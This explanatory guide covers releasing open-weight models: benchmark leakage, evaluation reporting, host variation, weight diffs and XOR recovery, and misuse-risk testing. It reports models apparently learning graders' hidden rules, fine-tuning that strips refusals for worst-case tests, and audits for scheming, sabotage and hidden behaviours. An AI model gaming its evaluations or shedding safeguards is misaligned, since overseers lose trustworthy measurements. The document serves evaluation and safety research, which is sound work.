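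Keeping some questions private gives better protection. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, has 1,865 tasks divided into public, held-out and commercial parts, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. If a model scores much higher on the public tasks than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. This comparison works only if the team divides the questions at random before testing any models. Whenever the team sends the private questions to another company's hosted model, it has to trust that company not to train on them.

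*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on 89 programming tasks in their original form and in a version with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops suggest that the models were overfit to the originals, though some altered tasks may be harder. A team can check whether they are harder by giving both versions to people who have seen neither.

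The same researchers looked for signs that models had learned the grading rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. An automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in normal use, stated rules missing from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi-K3 did so on 1. When prompted to list its instructions for a task that asked for a four-part harmony, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the grader checks. This is weaker evidence than ERNIE's copied typo, because harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges.

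A small team would probably do best to publish most of the queries with a marker string, keep a random fifth private and write new ones for the next model. With 180 queries, though, the private fifth is only 36, and a score on them has a margin of error of about 16 points. That is precise enough to detect wholesale memorisation of the published queries, but not a modest advantage from having seen them.

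### Withholding dangerous-capability questions

Some questions are harmful to publish even if no model trains on them. Developers commonly withhold detailed questions about making biological or chemical weapons, along with the model answers and marking schemes. They sometimes also withhold working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A good question can reveal which step of a process is difficult, and its marking scheme may show how to get past it. The Apertus team withheld its criteria for manual misuse testing for this reason.

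If the queries aren't published, outsiders can't tell why a model scored low. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have refused to answer, or the questions may be faulty. Faults are common even in tests that many people have checked. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also broken.

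There is little reason to expect fewer faults in secret tests. If the marking scheme for a programming test rejects correct answers, the model looks worse than it is, and the developer has good reason to complain. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same fault makes the model look safer than it is, so the developer has less reason to look for it.

A team can reduce this cost without publishing the questions:

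- It can report how many questions there were, what broad topics they covered, how often the model refused and how human experts scored.
- It can publish harmless questions of similar difficulty, so that outsiders can judge the style and marking.
- It can let an independent evaluator see the full test and publish an opinion on it.
- It can publish a hash of the whole file before testing, which would later let an evaluator confirm that nobody had changed the questions.

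Independent review is the most valuable of these, because the developer writes all the others itself. The public still has to trust a small group of people, which is reasonable when the developer is keeping a weapons question private but not when it is withholding a request for a rap song.

### What to publish with the queries

A list of questions alone doesn't let anyone repeat a result. The release should also include:

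- **the models' answers**, so that readers can spot faults and new judges can rate the same text even after a hosted model has gone
- **the judge's instructions**, including whether it could call a tie, and the individual verdicts
- **the sampling settings**, such as temperature (how randomly the model picks words), the maximum answer length and the number of attempts
- **the prompt format**, including any system prompt and worked examples
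- **the test software**, with its version number and any changes the team made

The Stanford NLP directory of Koala results is a good example. It has separate files for the requests, the answers, the scores on each question and the settings of the run. The directory's name also shows that GPT-4 was both the model tested and the judge, so readers know that the scores may favour its own answers. Gudibande and colleagues also set a good example by releasing their code, models and anonymised human ratings.

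### GLM-5.3's evaluation notes

Tests of AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, need much longer notes than a chatbot comparison. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists scores on 16 tests, with notes on 15. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, Z.ai ran the model in Claude Code 2.1.207, Anthropic's program that lets a model use a computer, and averaged three attempts per task, each limited to 600 turns and 10 hours. Z.ai also names the model that judged one of the tests and warns that anyone reproducing the results should leave the reasoning effort at its maximum.

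Z.ai discloses that it changed how two of the tests check for cheating. It found that the automatic checks were rejecting legitimate work, so it replaced them with a language model that inspected the solutions. This may well have improved the tests, but the scores are no longer strictly comparable with those of developers who kept the original checks.

ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. The card reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70. According to the notes, these are adjusted hours, not clock time. Z.ai rescaled the time each model spent generating text by a typical speed for that model (115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3), then added the time spent on other work.

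noze takes this to mean that each model could generate the same number of tokens. The note also allows another interpretation, in which Z.ai divided each model's tokens by its typical speed to estimate how long the work would normally take. Two hours would then allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000, ignoring the other work. Kimi K3 would need six hours to generate 864,000. On that interpretation, the fairest comparison at equal length is GLM-5.3's 105 tasks with Kimi K3's 70, a much smaller lead than 105 to 36. GLM-5.3 is ahead either way, but a formula in the note would have settled how far.

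noze also points out that Z.ai lists only three models as ones it tested on ExploitGym itself, so the other scores in that row presumably come from elsewhere. A reader should be cautious about comparing them.

ProgramBench, on which GLM-5.3 scored 19.0, is the only test without a note. A user on the model's Hugging Face discussion page asked which agent program Z.ai had used for that test. Other users have added results from their own tests, including one on which the model solved 12 of 77 long tasks. They can run these tests because the weights are public.

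### The same weights on different hosts

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a hosting company to run it, and the model's evaluation score depends partly on which company they choose.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran the model on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (ndurner) reports that Amazon's and Google's services scored about 10% below the leader. Each host gave 960 answers, which leaves a margin of about 3 points for random variation between runs, so the gap was probably real. ndurner adds that the hosts' results have since improved.

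Scores for the same model still varied between services in May 2026. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running one model and lists AIME scores from 41.5 to 51.0, a gap of 9.5 points, although its caption gives the gap as 12.5. It attributes the gap to faster versions of the model that store numbers in 8 bits.

Software can matter as much as precision. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The test checked tool calling, which is the model's ability to correctly ask other programs to do things. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors. The same weights on vLLM's default setup performed so badly that the author called the result "broken".

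Moonshot responded to such problems with *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test that compares hosts' tool calls with those of its own service. With Kimi K2.6, it released a broader version, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which gives reference scores with the exact settings. On AIME 2025, for example, a host should average about 98.4% over 32 runs at a temperature of 1.0, with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis began publishing an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves, compared with a copy of the official weights that Artificial Analysis runs itself.

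Testers who evaluate open weights should report the host, the date and the numerical precision, or run the model themselves. The releaser can help by publishing reference answers to a small set of queries. Fifty queries would be enough to expose a badly broken setup, but the margin of error, about 14 points, would be too wide to detect a loss of only a few points of accuracy.

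## Publishing a weight difference against the base model

Most teams that release weights now upload the complete fine-tuned model. In spring 2023, several teams published their LLaMA fine-tunes as weight diffs because of Meta's licence, and anyone who wants to rebuild those models may still need to know how the diffs work. Engineers and researchers now use the same arithmetic to save storage and to study how fine-tuning changes a model.

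### Subtraction and recovery

A model keeps its weights in named blocks of numbers called tensors, most of which are matrices. To make a diff, a script goes through the tensors by name and subtracts each base weight from the fine-tuned weight in the same position. A user who has the base model reverses the calculation:

diff = fine-tuned − base

fine-tuned = base + diff

If a base weight is 0.50 and fine-tuning raised it to 0.52, the diff has 0.02 in that position.

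In EasyLM, one script does both jobs. EasyLM's *Checkpointing* gives its purpose as helping people release fine-tuned models whose base model isn't public. Rebuilding Koala takes three steps:

1. Convert Meta's LLaMA files to EasyLM's streaming format, which stores the tensors one after another so that a program doesn't have to hold the whole model in memory.
2. Add the diff to the converted LLaMA weights.
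3. Convert the result to Hugging Face's format, if another program is going to run it.

The command for the second step looks like this, with shortened file names:

```
python -m EasyLM.scripts.diff_checkpoint \
  --streaming=True --recover_diff=True \
  --load_base_checkpoint='params::llama_7b' \
  --load_target_checkpoint='params::koala_7b_diff_v2' \
  --output_file='koala_7b'
```

With `--recover_diff=False`, the script subtracts instead of adding. The prefix `params::` indicates that a file is in the streaming format. Koala's instructions, reposted on Hugging Face, have a small mistake in the command for the first step, where the module's name ends in ".py". Python doesn't accept that ending after `-m`. The commands on the Hugging Face page for *koala 13B HF*, a merged copy, omit the ".py".

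Vicuna's command is simpler because FastChat downloads the delta itself:

```
python3 -m fastchat.model.apply_delta \
  --base-model-path llama-7b \
  --delta-path lmsys/vicuna-7b-delta-v1.1 \
  --target-model-path vicuna-7b
```

According to FastChat, applying the delta to the base model takes about 30 gigabytes of CPU memory for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60 for the 13-billion one. The script loads the base and the delta together, and each takes two bytes per weight. A low-memory option splits the files into pieces and can keep peak memory use below 16 gigabytes.

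### What has to match

| What must match | What happens if it doesn't | Does the script notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The sum is a different model | Not if the two bases have the same layout |
| File format | Tensors may have other names or a different internal order | Usually only if the names differ |
| Tokenizer | The model may receive the wrong token numbers | Only if files are missing |
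| Embedding size | Two matrices have different numbers of rows | Yes |
| Number type | The weights come back slightly wrong | No |

Many of the errors that users reported came from the embedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary. LLaMA's has 32,000 rows. In the Hugging Face discussion *RuntimeError*, the user zeroc couldn't merge the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna because one matrix had 32,000 rows and the other had 32,001. Another user's script hit the same mismatch on the first of 403 tensors and stopped. LMSYS replied that this user had probably combined old weights with a new version of FastChat. The first Vicuna weights need FastChat 0.1.10 or earlier, while version 1.1 of the weights needs FastChat 0.2 or later.

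For version 1.1, the Vicuna team left the tokenizer files out of the delta because they were the same as LLaMA's. According to the discussion *Maybe some tokenizer files are missing?*, some users then got a missing-tokenizer error until they updated FastChat. K2, another LLaMA fine-tune, similarly omitted the tokenizer from its delta. Its developers changed the normal mode of their copy of the script, *apply_delta.py*, to take the tokenizer from the base model. The low-memory mode still looks for it in the delta's folder, so it would probably fail for users who don't have enough memory for the normal mode.

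Teams that add tokens have to deal with the extra rows. The Alpaca team added one token to pad short examples, so its script adds a matching row to LLaMA before doing any arithmetic. The Chinese group Fengshenbang-LM added about 7,000 Chinese tokens, which gave its embedding 39,424 rows. The group explained in its reply to zjtzpanxb, in *Step 2 error:The size of tensor a (32000) must match the size*, that its script skips the addition for the embedding and the output layer. The release must therefore contain those two matrices in full, which weakens the argument that a diff distributes only the team's own contribution.

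Adding a diff to the wrong base model may not produce an error message, which makes the mistake harder to notice. For example, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model has the same layout as LLaMA's, so a script could add Koala's diff to it without an error. The result would probably still write fluent English, and a careless tester might mistake it for Koala.

Someone who recovers the right weights can still format the prompt incorrectly. Koala's instructions warn against putting a space between the label that introduces the model's turn and the reply, because EasyLM tokenizes the two separately.

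### Rounding in 16-bit formats

A computer stores a 16-bit float as a sign, an exponent and a few binary digits, so it can represent only some numbers exactly. The gaps between these numbers widen as the numbers get larger. In float16, one of two common 16-bit formats, neighbouring values are 1/16,384 apart near 0.1 and 1/2,048 between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose a base weight is 1.0 and the fine-tuned weight is 0.09998:

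1. The true difference is −0.90002.
2. The closest values that float16 can store are −0.89990 and −0.90039, so the script stores −0.89990.
3. Adding 1.0 gives 0.10010 instead of 0.09998.

The recovered weight is about 0.12% too high. The error is larger in bfloat16, EasyLM's default format, because it keeps fewer digits. The closest bfloat16 value to 0.1 is 0.10010, and with the same base weight the recovered value is 0.10156, about 1.5% too high.

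Subtraction is exact when the two weights have the same sign and neither is more than twice the other in size, so adding the diff to the base returns exactly the fine-tuned weight. Weights that more than doubled also come back exactly or almost exactly, because the difference is smaller than the fine-tuned weight and float16 can store it at least as finely. Most errors therefore affect weights that fine-tuning cut by more than half or moved across zero.

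Fine-tuning rarely changes a large weight by much. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with their base model and found the differences were small and centred on zero. Float16 rounding changes a stored difference by at most about 1/2,000 of its size, so the error in a small difference is tiny. Users are unlikely to notice a change in the answers, but the recovered file may differ from the original, which matters to anyone trying to repeat an experiment exactly.

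A team can avoid nearly all of this by using 32-bit numbers. The Alpaca team, which at first held back its weights, later published a 32-bit diff. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *weight diff*, load both models in 32-bit precision, subtract, and save the result without converting it back. This format recovers 0.09998 exactly, but the file is twice as large as a 16-bit diff.

### XOR releases

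A team can also compare the stored bits directly. The operation XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. Applying it again with the same base restores the original bits. In hexadecimal, which writes four bits as one character, float16 stores 1.0 as 3C00 and 0.09998 as 2E66:

3C00 xor 2E66 = 1266

3C00 xor 1266 = 2E66

Nothing is rounded, so recovery is always exact if the user has exactly the right base. But XOR is much less forgiving when the base is slightly wrong. Suppose the user's copy of LLaMA has 0.99951, the next float16 value below 1.0:

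| Method | What the file contains | Recovered from 1.0 | Recovered from 0.99951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | −0.89990 | 0.10010 | 0.09961 |
| XOR | 1266 | 0.09998 | 0.04373 |

With subtraction, the recovered weight is off by about as much as the base, but with XOR it is less than half what it should be, because 1.0 and 0.99951 are close in value but have very different bit patterns.

At least two LLaMA fine-tunes used XOR in spring 2023. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, published its 30-billion-parameter model this way. Pygmalion 7B, a model for fictional conversations, used the same method. PygmalionAI's *xor_codec.py* (2023) dates from 29 April, and until 8 May PygmalionAI also used the script on the small text files that came with the weights.

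### Checking that recovery worked

A releaser can publish a checksum, or hash, of each file for users to compare with the files they recovered.

OpenAssistant published checksums for Meta's original files, the converted files, and the finished model. It also listed the exact version of every library and warned that other versions could produce incompatible files. The process is tedious to follow, but users can tell from the checksums which step went wrong.

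*Pygmalion 7B* gives checksums only for the finished model, and users must convert LLaMA with the script for their own version of the library. Infinity4B, in *Unable to recover checkpoints in applying the XORs*, followed these steps and got seven small files right, but both weight files were wrong. Infinity4B had already checked the LLaMA files and the XOR files, so the conversion is the most likely cause. A checksum for the converted files would have shown whether it was. Nobody had answered the question on the page.

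Alpaca's script uses a looser test, which adds up all the recovered weights and stops if the total isn't within 0.01 of 50637.1836. According to a comment in the code, this isn't a rigorous check. It should catch a missing or badly damaged file, but it would miss two swapped tensors because the total would be the same. The script then prompts the model to list three technologies that make life easier. This is a sensible extra test because a badly damaged model will usually produce gibberish.

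File checksums can also be too strict. Two libraries may package identical weights differently, giving the files different checksums. Publishing a hash of the numbers in each tensor would avoid this and show which tensor was wrong.

### Whether a diff restricts access

People needed LLaMA to use Koala's diff, but about a day after the diff reached Hugging Face, they could download the full model without it. The Koala team uploaded the diff on 6 April 2023, according to the commit history of young-geng's *koala*. On 7 April, TheBloke (2023), in *koala-7B-HF*, posted the merged 7-billion-parameter model, ready to run. TheBloke, a Hugging Face user who converted many models for others, did the same for the 13-billion version. The commands TheBloke lists download LLaMA from another Hugging Face repository under TheBloke's name, not from Meta.

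Others also released merged weights for Vicuna and Pygmalion. In *RuntimeError*, a discussion of errors with the first Vicuna weights, a user offered merged weights for version 1.1 so that others "wouldn't need to merge the deltas". PygmalionAI asked users to request LLaMA from Meta through a form, but anyone could skip that step by downloading *pygmalion-7b*, a merged copy from Neko-Institute-of-Science that was still available in July 2026.

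The leak of LLaMA made this faster, but the method would have been fragile without it. A diff restricts access only as well as the controls on the base model do, and only until someone with approved access uploads a merged copy. Meta was approving researchers at many institutions, and any of them could have uploaded one. If nobody outside the developer could get the base model, the diff would restrict access very well, but it would also be useless to researchers.

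OpenAssistant didn't rely much on restricted access to LLaMA either. Its instructions link to another model for users who can't obtain LLaMA, and say that some people had used it successfully as the base, but that the project wouldn't support this.

Publishing a diff let the university teams avoid distributing LLaMA themselves, and it discouraged people who couldn't run a script or didn't have enough memory. TheBloke's pages also repeat Koala's research-only terms, so the stated conditions remained after the technical barrier was gone. But a team worried about misuse shouldn't count a diff as a safeguard.

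The Vicuna team eventually stopped using deltas:

| Version | Date in 2023 | Base | Form | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 March | LLaMA | Delta | First release |
| 1.1 | 12 April | LLaMA | Delta | New marker between turns; a correction to how training scored the answers |
| 1.3 | 22 June | LLaMA | Merged weights | Twice as much ShareGPT data |
| 1.5 | 1 August | Llama 2 | Merged weights | New base; versions that accept longer text |

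Other people had been sharing merged copies of Vicuna for some time before version 1.3 came out. So publishing merged weights gave determined users little they didn't already have, and it prevented mismatched rows and missing tokenizers for everyone else.

### How Koala's diff has lasted

A diff is a poor archive format because it can't be used alone. Restoring Koala from its diff also requires the original LLaMA, the recovery script and libraries old enough to run it. If any of these disappears, even an intact diff may be useless.

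The European Open Source AI Index still listed the Koala team's Google Drive folder as empty in March 2026, but the files had other homes:

| Copy | Form | Latest evidence that it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive folder linked by the team | Diff | Listed as empty in March 2026 |
| young-geng's repository on Hugging Face | Diff, three files | File listing from November 2024 |
| Logophoman's backup on Hugging Face | Diff, 7 billion parameters only | September 2025 |
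| TheBloke's 7-billion-parameter model | Merged | March 2026 |
| TheBloke's 13-billion-parameter model | Merged | July 2026, with 182 downloads in the previous month |

The hosting company behind Featherless AI's *koala 7B HF* (2023) also still listed the merged model in June 2026.

The official repository's short description doesn't explain how the two versions of the diff for the 13-billion-parameter model differ, so a researcher trying to repeat the April 2023 evaluation can't tell from it which file the team tested.

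*koala-7b-diff* is a simple and useful copy of the diff, which Logophoman uploaded to a separate account. A releaser can provide a second copy from the start by depositing the files with two different organisations, along with checksums and the recovery script. If the licence allows it, one copy should be the complete model.

If every official diff were lost, someone with the LLaMA weights and the merged Koala weights could make a new one by subtracting the first from the second. It might not match the original exactly because of rounding, but it would be close enough for most research.

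### Adapters and compressed diffs

Koala's 7-billion-parameter diff takes up 13.5 gigabytes, as much as the merged model that TheBloke posted, because an uncompressed file uses as many bytes to store a small difference as a large weight.

Teams that want a small file can train an adapter instead. In the common method called LoRA, the base weights stay fixed, and training adjusts two narrow matrices whose product is added to a large one:

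fine-tuned matrix = base matrix + B × A

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter consists of two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096). Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Such adapters for the four attention matrices in each of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's 32 layers would take up about 34 megabytes, roughly 1/400 the size of Koala's diff.

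An adapter, like a weight difference, works only with its base model. But a team normally has to choose an adapter before training, because the change from a full fine-tune usually doesn't fit into an adapter's two narrow matrices. Some training software now has default settings designed for adapters. AgileRL's *Saving and Loading LLM Checkpoints* describes one that saves only the adapters.

A team that has already fine-tuned every weight can compress the weight difference afterwards. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) stores the direction of each weight's change as a single bit, plus one scale for each row or column of the matrix, whichever reproduces the fine-tuned layer's output better. If every weight in a row moved by 0.002, some up and some down, the row could be stored as one bit per weight and a scale of 0.002. Training adjusts the scales to keep the compressed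 model's outputs close to the fine-tuned model's.

| Form of the change to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full diff in float16 | 33.6 MB | Exact apart from rounding |
| One-bit directions with a scale per row | 2.1 MB | Approximate |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.26 MB | Complete, if the team trained the model this way |

The savings grow as more models share a base. *D-QRELO* (2026) gives the storage for *K* fine-tuned models as (1 + ρ*K*) times the size of one model, where ρ is the compressed size of a diff as a fraction of the full size. If each diff shrinks to a tenth of the full size, the base and 20 diffs take three times the space of one model, compared with 20 times for 20 full models.

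Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in early 2025. These took up more than 99% of the space used by the base and fine-tuned models they identified. Hugging Face told them that it wouldn't accept compression that changed the weights, so they used a lossless method, XORing fine-tuned models with their base models. Most of the bits match, so the result has long stretches of zeros that compress well. Combined with removing duplicate tensors, this cut the storage for 1,742 randomly chosen models by 49.5%.

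XOR diffs work even better between versions of a model that are close together in training. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) compressed the differences between successive checkpoints of Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to as little as 38% of their original size. Differences between later checkpoints compressed best, as the model converged.

Fireworks, the hosting company, uses XOR to update a model on its servers while training continues. Fireworks AI's *checkpointing and hotload* puts a full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 16 gigabytes and a diff at roughly a tenth of that. The server must already have the right earlier version, and a checksum helps catch errors. Koala's users also needed the right starting weights and a way to catch errors, but at Fireworks software keeps track of the versions.

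### Adding a diff to a related model

A diff can also be useful with a base model other than the one it was computed from. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the weight difference between one Llama version's base and fine-tuned models and added it to another version's base model. Adding the Llama 3.1 diff to the Llama 3.0 base, or the 3.0 diff to the 3.1 base, produced a model that followed instructions well without further training. The result often performed about as well as the target version's own fine-tuned model.

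A small team could save a lot of money this way when its base model is updated, although it would still need to rerun its evaluations. The method presumably works because the two Llama versions are closely related, so a weight in a given position has a similar function in both. This wouldn't be true of two models that started from different random weights, even if their matrices had the same shapes.

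*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes aligning such models before transferring the change, again without retraining or extra data. If one model has more layers, the paper suggests removing some of them or repeating the smaller model's last block. It also warns that developers need to keep checking transferred models for biases and errors.

Adapters can also change a model in ways its users don't expect. Featherless AI's *Koala 7B SuperHOT 8K fp16* describes a version of Koala that accepts 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the original team's setup. TheBloke made it by merging Koala with Kaio Ken's SuperHOT adapter. SuperHOT was originally meant for sexual content, so someone who wanted Koala only for longer documents would also get the effects of that training.

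### Studying what fine-tuning changed

Researchers compare base and fine-tuned models because the change is probably easier to understand than the whole model. Fine-tuning usually takes much less computation than the original training and has narrower aims. Many worrying behaviors also appear during fine-tuning, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in how training scores answers. The Alignment Forum post *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why* therefore suggests that comparing the models could help developers catch problems before deployment.

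Weight differences can help establish where a model came from. Wang and colleagues found that the weights of Llama-3.1-8B differ much more from those of Mistral-7B fine-tunes than from those of its own fine-tunes. They also sorted 311 models into families by counting the bits that differed between them. Such comparisons could fill some of the gaps that Lu and colleagues found in public records, which often don't make clear which model another was derived from.

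Finding out what a model learned is harder, because a reader can't interpret a list of billions of small differences. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead gives both models the same text and compares the scores they assign to every possible next token. Subtracting the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's shows which tokens fine-tuning made more likely. Fine-tuning on recipes, for example, might repeatedly raise the scores of words like "simmer", even in unrelated text. The method can then sort these tokens into separate lists for separate effects of fine-tuning.

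In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to get fine-tuned models to describe their own changes in plain language. They trained an adapter on artificial weight differences whose effects they already knew. With this adapter applied, another compatible fine-tuned model describes how it has changed. In two early tests, models accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge they had gained in fine-tuning.

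The adapter could be very useful for auditing a model like Koala, whose training data is partly private. But a clean report wouldn't prove that the model has no hidden behaviour, because the adapter was trained on artificial examples and may miss changes unlike them.

All of this work is easier when both models are public, and nobody needs to publish a separate diff because anyone can compute it. If its licence allows, a team should publish the complete fine-tuned weights and identify the exact base model version. It should also expect people to isolate whatever post-training added, including any dangerous capability, and try adding it to other models.

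## Testing what misuse the weights would make possible

Because a team can't recall published weights, it needs to find out beforehand what harm they could make possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. This added harm is the marginal risk of the release. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if anyone can download a dozen others that do it equally well.

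### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework based on threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. For a set of weights, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, for what purpose and with what resources.
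2. Measure what those people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and other models.
3. Measure what they could do with the new model after removing its safeguards.
4. Compare the two results.
5. Allow for defences, including ones that people could build in response.
6. Write down the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found gaps in six.

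Removing the safeguards before testing is a later addition to the procedure. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the refusal rate of the released version mainly shows what a casual user will encounter.

Teams often leave the first step vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing an attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details affect which test is appropriate. For example, a trial with experienced virologists is poor evidence of how much a model would help a novice.

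The comparison also needs more participants than a team might expect. Suppose 30 volunteers try a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one, using search engines and existing models, and 6 succeed. Another 30 also have the new model, and 9 succeed. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the new model, but the 95% margin of error is about 22 points, so the true effect could be zero or 30 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 volunteers in each group. Finding "no significant increase" in a small trial therefore doesn't show that the marginal risk is small.

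Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two threats as of early 2024. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They considered the marginal risk substantial for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because people were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals, and many of those models could run on a laptop or phone.

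The judgement about software flaws depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Much of the dispute in 2026 is about whether that assumption is still true. The framework also doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so a team still has to decide how much marginal risk to accept.

### Alpaca's release argument

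The Alpaca team gave a short argument for publishing nearly everything. Taori and colleagues wrote that once the recipe was public, the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk, given the simplicity of the recipe". With the unstated step filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. The team is going to publish the training recipe, because it thinks the benefits to research outweigh the risks.
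2. The recipe is simple, and following it costs less than $600.
3. Anyone who wants to misuse Alpaca could therefore make a similar model without the team's files.
4. So publishing the data, code and weights adds little risk.

The second premise was true, and LLaMA had already leaked, so people outside the approved institutions could obtain the base model. The third step is true only of people who can rent a machine with eight graphics processors and run a training script. Someone who can download a file but can't train a model would gain more from the weights than a $600 saving. Alpaca was also a weak model by later standards, which limited the harm such a person could do with it.

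The first premise needs a separate argument. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people, including bad actors, would learn from the recipe that certain capabilities were feasible. They hoped it would also prompt researchers to work on defences. If a team considers each part only after deciding to publish the others, each part will seem to add little, and the team could justify almost any release. It should also compare publishing the whole package with publishing nothing.

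The argument is strongest when the recipe is cheap to follow and the base model is public, as with Koala, whose training run cost under $100. It fails when training is expensive, or when the data or skill is scarce. For example, very few people could afford to follow the recipe for the larger Apertus 1.5 model, but anyone with suitable hardware can run the finished weights. If specialists spent months writing the training examples, publishing them could save an attacker most of the work, even if the training took only an afternoon.

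### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they had in mind as someone who has machine learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

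The researchers first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. They didn't publish any of these versions.

For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards.

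| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the others; generally the best of the open models |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before the extra training, but within the margin of error; below o3 |
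| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

One internal test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, which is about 20%. A team that tested only the release version would have learned almost nothing about the model's knowledge.

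OpenAI's policy defines "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions hadn't reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability open models already offered.

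The study probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open models than it was, because the researchers didn't fine-tune those models for harm. Other limitations could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, the hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

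An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

A marginal comparison can mislead over a series of releases. If each of ten successive models scores three points higher than the best open model before it, every release may look like a small step, but the tenth model scores 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at absolute risk too. A team can do this by setting a fixed capability level at which it won't publish the weights, whatever is already available.

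### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in a similar way. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test.

The company's own evaluations covered weapons-related knowledge and hacking, a wider range of harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar. The paired prompts came in 17 languages and included images and audio.

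Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests of dangerous capabilities. The fine-tuned models gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

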